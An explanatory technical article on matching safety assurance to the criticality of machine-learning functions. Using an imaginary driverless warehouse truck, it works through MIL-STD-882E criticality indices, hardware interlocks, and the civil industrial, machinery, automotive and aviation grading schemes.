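# Matching safety assurance to the criticality of a machine-learning function, and the use of human and hardware interlocks

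## Why safety effort is graded, and what a learned function changes

Safety engineers look for ways a system could hurt people or destroy property, and reduce that danger to a level society will tolerate. They developed their methods for aircraft, railways, weapons, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. As software came to control more of these systems, engineers needed a rule for how closely to examine each part of it. Several industries arrived at much the same rule: each function is graded by the harm its failure could cause, and the grade determines how much analysis and testing the developers must do. This rule is poorly suited to machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written instructions.

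### The warehouse truck and the basic terms

The example throughout is an imaginary driverless warehouse truck, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. It weighs 1,500 kilograms with its load, travels at up to 2 metres per second, and shares its aisles with people who pick goods from the shelves on foot. A forward-facing camera takes ten images a second. A neural network, trained on labelled pictures of warehouse aisles, marks the people it detects in each image. A short conventional program then checks whether any of them are in the truck's path within 4 metres and, if so, commands the brakes. The truck needs 2 metres to stop, 1 metre in the half-second before the brakes take hold and 1 metre while braking.

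*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a repeating cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Here, the camera does the sensing, the network does the understanding, the conventional program does the deciding, and the brakes do the acting. The whole job, from image to brake, is a function, meaning something the system must do. It is a learned function because one of its steps, understanding, comes from training data.

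Most of the remaining terms come from the US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. A mishap is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness or damage, such as the truck hitting a person. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, such as the truck moving towards a person whom the network has not detected. Severity is the magnitude of a mishap's potential consequences, probability is the likelihood that the mishap will occur, and risk combines the two. The probability of a mishap differs from the chance that the network makes an error, since many errors happen when nobody is in the way.

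Engineers often use two other terms that the standard does not define. A safe state is a condition in which the hazard cannot cause harm. The truck is in a safe state when it is standing still with the brakes on, provided it is not blocking a fire exit. An aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe state. An interlock is a control, separate from the learned function, that prevents or stops a hazardous action. A crude example is a bumper switch that cuts the truck's drive power on contact.

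The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats safety as risk below a tolerable level. That level depends on context, so a system isn't simply safe or unsafe. For example, the same aircraft may have a different tolerable risk in military service than in commercial service.

### Grading by consequence and control

No developer can examine everything with equal care, and a fault in the truck's brake command matters more than a fault in its battery display. Civil aviation grades safety effort by the consequence of failure. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) outlines the scheme, in which a system safety assessment assigns each software component a level from A, for failures with catastrophic effects, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. The level determines which objectives the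 developers must meet and how independent the checking must be.

The Department of Defense also considers how much control the software has, so two programs that can contribute to the same fatal accident may need different levels of scrutiny. If only the truck's software can command the brakes, its failure to detect a person may cause a collision. With a separate device that can also stop the truck in time, the software and the device must both fail before anyone is hurt. The standard therefore requires less effort as the software's control decreases, on a scale set out in its tables.

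Engineers can grade hardware by its probability of failure, because a manufacturer can run ten thousand relays until some of them fail and count the failures. Section 4.4 of the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E rejects this approach for software, because determining the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical ...". Software is usually specific to one application, so the failure record of a program written for one truck doesn't carry over to another. Software also doesn't wear out; it fails when a particular input triggers a fault that was there from the start.

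For the most dangerous functions, making up for the missing history by testing until the failure rate is clear would take too long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing, for both ordinary software and software with built-in fault tolerance. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, after a test with no failures, a developer needs e^(−λT) to be at most 0.05, so T must be at least about 3/λ. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, T is 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous running by one truck. For one failure in 100,000 hours, a hundred trucks could finish in about four months. Even then, the test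 has to resemble real use, and strictly, any change to the software restarts the count. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

Completed tasks therefore substitute for the failure rate that nobody can measure. The Department of Defense calls the required depth and breadth of software analysis and verification the "level of rigor", and expects the completed tasks to raise confidence that the software will perform as specified. If a programme skips the tasks required for the most demanding grade, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and its manager must decide whether to pay for the tasks or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

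The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, rests on the same idea. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) states the principle that adequate rigour in development can reduce the residual risk from software failure to an acceptable level. This is an assumption, and it provides no formula for converting completed reviews and tests into failures per hour. The safety record of industries that grade their software is encouraging. The National Academies committee cites a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flight sectors for commercial jets in 2022, equivalent to one person flying daily for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But that figure also reflects pilots, maintenance, air traffic control and much else, so it cannot show how much graded software work contributed.

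The military standard's reasoning is still current. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes Change 1, which the department issued in September 2023. The listed changes add considerations of civilian harm and make minor edits, but do not alter the software argument. A U.S. Air Force (2026) supplement dated 1 May still refers to that version.

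### Two responses to a high category

When a function is assigned to a demanding criticality category, its developers can do the extra assurance work or change the design so that less depends on the function. For the truck, the extra work would mean more analysis and testing of the detection function, across more warehouse conditions. A design change might be to add a scanner that stops the truck whenever anything comes close, regardless of what the camera network reports. Formally accepting the risk is also possible, but it leaves the truck as dangerous as before.

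Changing the surroundings can also reduce the demands on the automation. McDermid and colleagues cite London's Docklands Light Railway, which has long run trains autonomously, as a system with a good safety record. Physical barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic, so the automation has far less to recognise than it would in a vehicle on an open road or a truck in an aisle full of pickers.

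MIL-STD-882E ranks the possible changes from most to least effective. Under the standard, developers should always try to eliminate the hazard. Where that is impossible, they should work down the list to reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. The truck examples here are not from the standard.

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material. An enclosed conveyor could carry the goods, so that no truck moves among people at all.
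2. Alter the design to reduce the severity or probability of the mishap. Halving the truck's top speed to 1 metre per second cuts its energy of motion to a quarter and its stopping distance from 2 metres to 0.75.
3. Add engineered features or devices. These include interlocks that actively interrupt the sequence of events leading to the mishap, such as a scanner wired to cut drive power.
4. Provide warning devices. A horn or a flashing lamp alerts people, who must then move.
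5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Floor markings, rules about who may enter an aisle and high-visibility vests belong here.

For hazards in the two highest severity categories, the department advises against using the fifth group as the only measure. It also does not allow a hazard to be counted as eliminated because of training, warnings or protective equipment, however extensive. The ranking favors a hardware device that stops the truck, which is in the third group, over a supervisor who watches a screen and presses a stop button. The supervisor depends on an alarm, a procedure and training, which are in the bottom two groups. The order is a rule of engineering preference, and the standard does not measure how effective each group is. A well-placed operator could outperform a badly designed device.

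The truck's camera network is already a measure of the third kind, since it is meant to interrupt the sequence of events by which a moving truck injures someone. Under the standard, an item can count as safety-critical because it mitigates a hazard in one of the two highest severity categories, even if it could never cause the mishap by itself. An interlock can reduce reliance on the learned function, but it may then be safety-critical itself, and its developers must show that it works.

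### What training on data changes

McDermid and colleagues argue that the established principles of safety engineering still apply to autonomous systems. For instance, engineers must still search for single points of failure and remove or mitigate them. But engineers need to supplement the methods they use to show that a component does what it should, because those methods rely on someone having written down what the component should do and then written instructions to do it.

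The truck's conventional program fits that assumption. A requirement to brake for a person within 4 metres leads to a few lines of code that a reviewer can locate. Nothing in the network corresponds to the requirement "detect a crouching person". Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned component, while instructions determine that of a classical one. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers to reduce a measure of error on the examples. As the National Academies committee notes, nobody can yet read those numbers to find the gaps and mistakes in what the model has learned. This removes the basis for some of the tasks that the higher categories require, especially code analysis.

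Delseny and colleagues separate three sources of error. Approximation error arises because the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true relationship, even with the best possible settings. Estimation error arises because the training set is only a sample of the inputs that could occur. Optimisation error arises because the training procedure may stop at mediocre settings when better ones exist. More computing or a larger network may help with approximation and optimisation error, but estimation error depends on the training pictures. If the developers photographed the aisles only in summer, the training set may contain no pickers in bulky winter coats, and a review of the code will not reveal that gap.

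Unlike conventional software, a learned function comes with a measured error rate. Developers hold back some labelled images, run the trained network on them and count the mistakes. The resulting rate applies to the warehouse only as far as those images represent the warehouse, so it does not by itself give the failure probability that, according to section 4.4 of the military standard, is so hard to obtain. The National Academies committee adds that mathematical guarantees on such error rates exist but rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

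Differences in units also make error rates hard to compare. The National Academies committee compares a 5% error rate, considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known benchmark of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems must reach. It judges the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. That judgement may well be right, but the comparison does not establish it, because the first figure counts wrong answers per image and engineers normally state the second per hour of operation. The truck's camera produces 36,000 images an hour, so a 5% error rate would mean 1,800 wrong answers an hour. Most would be harmless, because the aisle is empty or the system gets the next image right. Converting errors per image into collisions per hour requires knowing how often people step into the path and whether errors tend to occur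 in consecutive images.

The network's errors probably cluster. Suppose it misses a person in 5% of images, and a single detection is enough to trigger the brakes. As the truck closes from 4 metres to 2, the last point at which it can stop in time, the camera takes ten images. If misses were random, the chance of missing the person in all ten would be 0.05 to the power of ten, or about one in ten trillion. But ten images taken within one second are nearly identical. A picker crouching in dark overalls under a broken lamp may be unlike anything in the training set, and then the network is likely to miss her in every image. According to the National Academies committee, a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and current methods struggle to recognise such inputs. The committee gives no measurements of how strongly errors cluster, so a developer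 would have to measure this for the warehouse in question. If one approach in a thousand presents a view of this kind, the truck will fail to brake in time roughly that often, and a faster camera will make almost no difference.

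## Assigning a category under the US military standard

To grade software under MIL-STD-882E, engineers list what the system has to do, judge the worst mishap that a failure of each function could cause, and judge how much control the software has over that mishap. They then look up these two ratings in a table to get the software criticality index, a number from 1 to 5 that sets the minimum analysis and testing. Severity 1 is the worst outcome, control category 1 means the software has the most control, and index 1 requires the most analysis and testing.

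The procedure has no special provision for learned functions, but it covers them because the Department of Defense defines software as computer instructions and computer data. The trained parameters in the warehouse truck's network therefore count as software, just like the truck's braking code.

### Listing the functions and judging severity

The list of functions comes from a functional hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each function failed to operate or operated incorrectly. For the truck, the list might include detecting people and braking, keeping the speed below 2 metres per second, steering along the aisle, and showing the battery charge. Each way of failing needs its own line because the consequences differ. If the detection function misses a picker, the truck may hit her. If it reports a picker who isn't there, the truck stops unnecessarily, and another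 truck might run into it.

A contractor has to perform this analysis, Task 208 in the standard, only if the contract names it. The severity and control tables apply to every programme whose contract invokes the standard, unless the relevant part of the department has formally approved tailored versions. A programme may therefore have to grade its software without being required by contract to do the analysis that normally supplies the list, although it must still identify its hazards systematically.

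The severity table has four categories:

| Severity category | Harm to people | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
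| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Any one of the outcomes in a row is enough to place a mishap in that row's category. A truck that wrecks $10 million of automated racking causes a Catastrophic mishap even if nobody is hurt.

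At top speed the loaded truck carries 3,000 joules of energy and could crush a picker against steel racking, so the failure to detect a person is Catastrophic. Halving the speed would cut the energy to 750 joules, but a 1,500-kilogram truck that keeps pushing could still kill someone it pins, so the category would stay the same. The table classifies a mishap by what it could cause and sets no threshold of likelihood. Engineers therefore can't assign a lower category by arguing that most collisions would only bruise people. Oddly, if one picker breaks a leg, spends a week in hospital and recovers fully, the mishap is Marginal, because a hospital stay counts as Critical only when at least three people may need one.

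### Judging how much control the software has

The software control category describes how much authority a function has within the whole system, taking into account anything else that could intervene when the software fails. The definitions below paraphrase the standard, but the truck examples are not from it.

1. Autonomous. The software controls hardware that could cause harm, and nothing else can safely detect a failure and intervene to prevent the mishap. The truck's detection function belongs here if only its software can apply the brakes.
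2. Semi-autonomous. The software controls such hardware but leaves enough time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. The category also covers software that displays information on which an operator must act immediately, so that a wrong or late display allows the mishap to happen. A screen that tells a supervisor when to press the stop button is an example.
3. Redundant fault tolerant. The software issues commands that a separate "control entity" must complete, and redundant, independent mechanisms guard against each defined hazardous condition. The category also covers software that supplies information for critical decisions, if several redundant and independent mechanisms back it up. The truck might qualify if its motor could run only with permission from two separate safety devices.
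4. Influential. The software gives an operator safety-related information for making decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap. A weekly report on crowded aisles, which a manager uses to plan routes, would fit.
5. No safety impact. The software doesn't control safety-significant hardware, and it neither supplies nor carries safety-significant or time-sensitive information. The count of parcels delivered per shift belongs here.

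The standard's 49 mandatory definitions do not include "control entity". *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) interprets the term as outside hardware, other software or a person that intervenes. On that reading, either a laser scanner or a supervisor that can detect the problem and act in time can move the truck out of category 1.

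### Reading the index from the matrix

Severity and control category together give the software criticality index:

| Software control category | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

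Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety-specific testing. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires nothing more once safety engineers judge that the function does not affect safety.

The software matrix resembles another table in the standard, which combines severity with probability to rate a risk as High, Serious, Medium or Low. The department warns that the software matrix does not assess risk. A function at index 3 may carry a large or small risk, and the index gives only the minimum work needed to find out which.

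The index changes unevenly between neighbouring cells. At Negligible severity, the first four control categories all give index 4, so an interlock does not change the index. Moving from category 1 to category 2 also leaves the index unchanged at Marginal and Catastrophic severity, even though an interlock seems most worth having at Catastrophic severity.

### Grading the truck

In the truck's basic design, only the camera network and the braking program can stop the truck. If the network misses a picker, nothing else will stop the truck. The function is therefore in control category 1 at Catastrophic severity, which gives it an index of 1.

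The developers could fit a laser scanner to the front of the truck. The scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and it cuts the drive power and applies the brakes whenever anything comes within 2.5 metres, regardless of the network's output. If the brakes respond to the scanner with the same half-second delay, the truck stops in 2 metres, half a metre short of the object. The scanner is an independent safety mechanism with time to act, so the learned function moves to category 2. The truck is safer, but the function's index is still 1, so the standard requires the same assurance work on it.

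To reach index 2, the developers need category 3. They could fit a scanner and a radar, each with its own power and wiring, and let the motor run only while both devices signal a clear path. The learned function could then request movement but not produce it alone, and either device could stop the truck if the other device and the network both failed. If an assessor accepts that the devices are independent enough, the function can be assigned category 3 and therefore index 2.

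Category 3 also requires the redundant mechanisms to cover each defined hazardous condition. A scanner that sweeps a flat beam near the floor will not detect a picker leaning out of a shelf bay at chest height. If the radar detects her, only one device covers that condition, and the learned function is in category 2 for it. If the radar also misses her, the function is in category 1. The same two devices may therefore support category 3 for people standing in the aisle but only category 1 for people leaning into it. The function must be given the more demanding category, because the same software handles both situations.

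An interlock pays off sooner at Critical severity. Imagine a smaller truck that weighs 150 kilograms loaded and travels at 1 metre per second. It carries 75 joules, one-fortieth of the large truck's energy. Suppose an injury analysis supports the claim that its worst credible mishap is a crushed foot with lasting disability. The grades for the two trucks are then:

| Safety devices | Control category | Index for the large truck (Catastrophic) | Index for the small truck (Critical) |
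|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One independent scanner | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Redundant independent devices for every defined hazardous condition | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Neither using the small truck nor fitting one scanner to the large truck improves the index by itself. Using the small truck with a scanner gives index 2, as does fitting redundant devices to the large truck. The choice depends on what the warehouse has to move, but the standard's order of preference places making the mishap less severe above adding a device.

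### The Navy's trial on learned functions

The step from index 1 to index 2 matters more for a learned function than for an ordinary program because index 2 does not require code analysis. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, funded by the Navy's ordnance safety office, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) examine how well the military procedure works for machine learning. They judge that developers probably could not complete the tasks required at index 1 for a learned function, and conclude that developers should aim for control category 3 wherever a failure could be Catastrophic.

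The delivery system in this example is invented, but its technology is based on existing naval research. Two pickup trucks carry two robots part of the way to a recipient, and the robots walk the rest. Each robot follows a satellite-navigation route from a mission planner that uses machine learning. Within a set distance of the recipient, a switch hands control to a neural network, which recognises the recipient's side profile and steers around obstacles. The packages are hazardous, so handing one to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap.

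The scenario shows why engineers must grade functions by their consequences. Another learned component adjusts the robots' speed so that both arrive together. The recipient won't wait for a second delivery, so a late robot might give its package to a bystander. The timing function is therefore safety-significant, even though it seems like a convenience and doesn't recognise people.

Nagy and colleagues found no gap in the grading step. A function gets the same severity, control category and index whether or not it uses machine learning, because the tables define severity by the outcome and the control category mainly by what else can intervene. Neither depends on whether the software's behaviour was programmed or learned from examples. Apart from this reasoning, the evidence comes from a single fictional system, which the researchers were still building when they published.

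The categories still apply to machine learning, but it can be harder to decide which one fits. The explanatory note to category 2 describes a system that detects software faults and alerts whoever must intervene. When the truck's network overlooks a crouching picker, the computer is working normally and the output looks like any other report of an empty aisle, so no fault alarm sounds. A supervisor who intervenes only when an alarm sounds would therefore not justify category 2 for this failure, but a scanner that takes its own distance measurements could.

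Nagy and colleagues propose a two-point test to identify "AI Type" functions, which call for extra questions from engineers. A function scores one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, instead of an equation that accurately represents the physics. It scores another if they built it from a sample instead of the full population of cases. A function with one or two points is an AI Type.

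The truck's network scores at least one point, since its training pictures are a sample of everything the camera could encounter. If the developers added computer-generated pictures, it would score two. The braking program scores nothing if its 4-metre threshold comes from an accurate equation for stopping distance, but it would score a point if an engineer instead estimated that distance from a sample of twenty test runs. The test therefore also covers ordinary software tuned on limited data, which makes it broader than its name suggests. That may be useful, since such software can also fail in situations its data didn't cover.

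They also propose adding three columns to the hazard-analysis table. One records the AI Type score and the algorithm. If the algorithm is a deep neural network, the entry should state whether there is enough training data and whether the developers considered older, simpler methods.

Another column records whether the function needs machine learning. The developers must explain whether they could write it as conventional software, or split its cases into groups that conventional code could handle. For the truck, conventional code could detect reflective vests by their brightness, which might cover most pickers. It could also stop the truck for any nearby object, but the truck might then halt constantly beside shelves and pallets. The developers would have to show that distinguishing people from pallets justifies relying on a network.

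The remaining column records why the function must be autonomous. Developers must document how the design could or could not include a person, or conventional hardware or software, as a check. If no check is possible, they must document the algorithm's weaknesses and expected success rate, where the training data came from, and whether there is enough of it. They must also state whether an outside party will review the data and validate the success rate.

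These columns do not change any grade by themselves, but they may prompt a team to add an interlock while the design is still easy to alter. Nagy and colleagues report no real programme in which the questions led developers to drop or restrict a learned function, so the practical benefit is unproven. Their remaining recommendations concern the detailed analysis that follows grading.

### Two ways to arrive at the wrong grade

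The standard defines the control category for a software function in the context of the system's behaviour. In the truck, that function runs from the image to the brake, and its category applies to the network too. A developer who graded the network alone might put it in category 4 or 5, on the grounds that it only labels pictures and has no authority over the brakes. This would be a mistake, because the braking program acts on whatever labels it receives, and the truck does not brake when the network misses a person.

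Assigning a single category to "the neural network" for all its uses can also create unnecessary work. If the company trains a similar network to count pallets for a stock report, a wrong count hurts nobody, so that function belongs in category 5.

Another mistake is to classify software as influential just because a person makes the final decision. Suppose the company redesigns the truck so that it no longer brakes itself. Instead, the network marks people on a map, and a remote supervisor must press a stop button when a marker appears in the truck's path. The developers might claim category 4 because the software only advises the supervisor. At Catastrophic severity, that category gives index 3, which requires neither design analysis nor code analysis.

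If the map is the supervisor's only source of information, the claim fails. When the network misses a picker, no marker appears, and the supervisor has no reason to press the button. The standard's description of category 2 covers this case, because a faulty display allows the mishap. The correct index is 1. A second source, such as direct sight of the aisle, would strengthen the case for category 3, but the standard requires several redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition.

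The wording of category 4 also casts doubt on such claims. It refers to "safety-related" information, a term the standard elsewhere reserves for Marginal or Negligible severity. On a strict reading, category 4 could never apply to a hazard that might kill someone, yet the matrix has a cell for that combination. Nagy and colleagues treat category 3 as the least demanding category available for software that controls hardware or supplies safety-critical information when the hazard is Catastrophic. An assessor who finds category 4 assigned to software with a potentially fatal hazard should therefore check what else the operator can see or hear.

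### Vague wording and a proposed remedy

Careful assessors may disagree because the category descriptions can be read in more than one way. Suppose the large truck's scanner reacts at 1.5 metres instead of 2.5. The truck covers 1 metre before the brakes take hold, which leaves half a metre for braking, and it hits the picker at about 1.4 metres per second, with half its original energy. One assessor could choose category 2 because its description includes mechanisms that "mitigate or control" a mishap. Another could choose category 1 because nothing prevents the collision. At Catastrophic severity the index is 1 in either case, but at Critical severity the choice of category would determine whether the index is 1 or 2.

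The explanatory notes also mix the software's complexity with its authority. The note to category 1 mentions "interacting parallel processors", and the note to category 2 mentions "no parallel processing". Neural networks commonly run on chips that calculate in parallel. Someone reading the notes literally might keep the truck's network in category 1 for that reason alone, however good the scanner is. That would defeat the purpose of considering independent safety mechanisms, but the text does not clearly rule it out.

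Category 3 raises a similar difficulty. Its description of software that issues commands includes both a control entity that completes the command and redundant mechanisms for each hazard. Tran and colleagues treat these as two separate ways to qualify, either through redundant controllers or through another party's agreement to each action. On their reading, a truck with enough redundant devices might qualify even if its software could start the motor alone. A stricter assessor would require both, so the design with two permission signals is the safer choice.

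Tran and colleagues searched the standard, its supporting documents and two research databases for instructions on assigning control categories, and found almost none. They propose a three-step method. Engineers first break each system function into smaller parts and allocate each part to software, hardware or a person. They then assign categories, starting with the whole function and moving down to its parts. Finally, they work back up, checking whether the categories of the parts justify a different category for the whole.

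Six rules guide the assignment of categories. A system function starts in category 1 unless information justifies another category, and engineers may move it to a less demanding category only when its structure matches that category's description. A part takes the category of the function above it by default, although parts in different physical components may have different categories. Software that serves several functions takes the most demanding of their categories. A function may also move to a less demanding category if all of its parts have done so. The first rule is especially useful for a learned function because the developers must justify any move away from category 1.

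The method's worked example is a car with three braking functions. Adaptive cruise control slows the car when the vehicle ahead slows, but the driver must keep watching and can brake independently, so this function is in category 2. Automatic emergency braking acts when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked. It is in category 1 because the analysis does not rely on the driver to detect the obstacle. Emergency brake assistance is in category 3 because it adds force only after the driver has pressed the pedal sharply. For failures that could be fatal, the matrix gives index 1 for adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, and index 2 for emergency brake assistance.

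All three functions have the same car, driver and brakes, so their categories differ largely because of assumptions about what the driver will do. If drivers stop watching the road while cruise control is on, the argument for category 2 weakens, even though the software is the same.

The example also shows that the rules can leave a category open to dispute. Tran and colleagues carry over category 2 from cruise control to the part of the emergency system that applies the brakes. In cruise control, that category depends on the driver keeping watch as a backup. Their analysis of emergency braking assumes no such backup, so the default rule appears to put the part in category 1. With a written tree, another assessor can at least find the exact point of disagreement. Tran and colleagues did not test whether the method makes assessors agree more often, and they give no figures for how often assessors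 disagree now.

### The current version and the planned revision F

The tables above come from the 2012 text and appear to remain in force. None of the 2023 Change 1 edits that Hales lists affects the severity, control or criticality tables. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still listed Change 1 as the most current version in June 2026.

The department does not appear to have published revision F by October 2026. Its working group first looked for a replacement from outside government. Hales reports that the group identified 31 candidates, found only one worth full evaluation, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix.

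According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a technical group led by the Air Force and Navy had identified 62 gaps in the existing standard by October 2024. The working group's specialist advisers included the department's artificial-intelligence office. DeLuca and Vega do not list the gaps, so it is unclear whether the vague control categories are among them. Revision F still needed a recommendation from the working group and approval from the department's standardisation council. The Air Force would then prepare it in increments, and some changes might be left for a revision G. In the meantime, a programme that wants clearer categories can write its own version of the tables and seek formal approval to use it.

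## Assigning a category in industry, cars, aircraft and medicine

The US military tables are based on how bad a mishap could be and how much control the software has over it. Civil schemes may also include how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. The schemes for industrial equipment attach a failure rate to each grade. A company selling the warehouse truck commercially would use one of the civil schemes, and could not get the grade by converting the military index.

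### Industrial equipment and machinery

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems in industry. Engineers use it to grade safety functions, each of which brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a particular hazardous event. They estimate the risk without the function, subtract the reduction provided by other measures, and compare the remainder with the tolerable risk. The difference determines the safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. SIL 4 is the most demanding, the reverse of the numbering in the military index.

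Suppose hydrogen leaks and reaches a flammable concentration in a ship's tank room once in 5 years, and then explodes unless a shutdown system closes the valves. If the owner can tolerate one explosion in 2,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in 400 leaks, a probability of 0.0025. The shutdown function therefore needs SIL 2, which covers probabilities from 0.001 up to 0.01. Each higher level divides both limits by ten.

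These probabilities apply to functions that are needed no more than once a year. For functions that are needed more often, such as the truck's person detection, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour.

Machine builders often use ISO 13849 instead, which has performance levels from a to e, with e the most demanding. Engineers assign a level by deciding whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether exposure is infrequent or frequent, and whether people could avoid the harm. Serious means death or a normally irreversible injury.

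| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible under some conditions | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slight, infrequent | a | b |
| Slight, frequent | b | c |
| Serious, infrequent | c | d |
| Serious, frequent | d | e |

If engineers can justify a low probability of the hazardous event, they may reduce the result by one level. The two standards use the same unit for their hourly limits:

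| Dangerous failures per hour | Safety integrity level | Performance level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | None |

These grades are less measurable than their rates make them look, because engineers calculate the rates from random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. For the software in the same safety function, both standards instead require development and testing practices, as the military standard does.

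### The truck under the machinery scheme

The truck could kill a picker, and pickers share its aisles all day, so the injury is serious and exposure is frequent. The level then depends on whether a picker could avoid the truck. Someone walking towards it could step into a shelf bay, which supports level d, but a picker crouching with her back to it has little chance, which supports level e. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires level d for detecting people, and it takes precedence over the general method because it covers a specific kind of machine.

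Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The basic truck's military index was 1, which specifies analyses and tests but no failure rate. Demonstrating the level d limit by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would require a hundred trucks to run continuously for almost three and a half years without a dangerous failure.

The camera network is unlikely to pass such a test. If it misses the person in one approach in a thousand, as assumed earlier, and the truck approaches someone ten times an hour, the truck fails to brake in time about once in 100 hours. If an assessor counted each miss as a dangerous failure, the rate would be 10,000 times the limit. Excluding misses because no hardware broke would lower the calculated rate without making the truck safer.

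The two schemes also respond differently to design changes. Halving the large truck's speed leaves its military index unchanged, but under the general machinery scheme the lower speed might give people time to escape, which would reduce the level from e to d. Switching to the small truck lowers the military severity from Catastrophic to Critical but leaves the machinery level unchanged, because the machinery scheme treats lasting disability and death alike.

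The schemes differ most when the company adds a laser scanner. The machinery scheme assigns the performance level to the job of stopping for people, whatever equipment does it. If the scanner can do that job alone at level d, the network needs no performance level and only lets the truck brake earlier and more smoothly. Under the military standard, the network's function stays at index 1 if the truck has a single scanner. The machinery argument works only for people the scanner can detect, so the truck would still rely on the network to protect someone leaning out above the scanner's flat beam.

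### Cars

ISO 26262 grades each hazard in a car by three ratings:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E1, for situations that most drivers meet less than once a year, to E4, for situations that occur on almost every journey or fill more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, through C2, where at least 90% could, to C3, where fewer could.

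The output is an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the most demanding. Adding the three ratings reproduces the standard's table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management, and a rating of zero on any scale means the hazard needs no ASIL.

Adaptive cruise control might fail to slow a car behind a slower vehicle on a motorway. The resulting collision could be fatal (S3), and drivers often follow other vehicles (E4). If at least 90% of drivers would brake in time (C2), the total is 9 and the hazard is ASIL C. If drivers have stopped watching the road and fewer than 90% would brake in time (C3), it is ASIL D. If 99% would, it is ASIL B. The driver's attention can therefore change the automotive grade by two levels. Under the military standard, the function gets index 1 at Catastrophic severity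 whether or not the analysis counts the driver as a backup.

A car may miss a pedestrian without having the kind of fault that ISO 26262 addresses. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes two other documents that fill this gap. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies in systems with complex sensors, such as a camera system that works as designed but cannot recognise a person in poor light. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the ISO 26262 development cycle by assigning AI-related safety requirements to the AI system. It is meant for use with the other two standards, so a car's learned detection function may have to satisfy all three.

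### Aircraft

Aviation's development assurance levels, A to E, depend on the failure condition, meaning the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people aboard. For large transport aircraft, each class of failure condition also has a probability limit:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Level | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 10⁻⁹ |
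| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a crew too overloaded to perform reliably | B | 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or possible injuries | C | 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | D | 10⁻³ |
| No safety effect | None | E | None |

The probability limit applies to the failure condition as a whole. Engineers assign software an assurance level rather than a failure probability.

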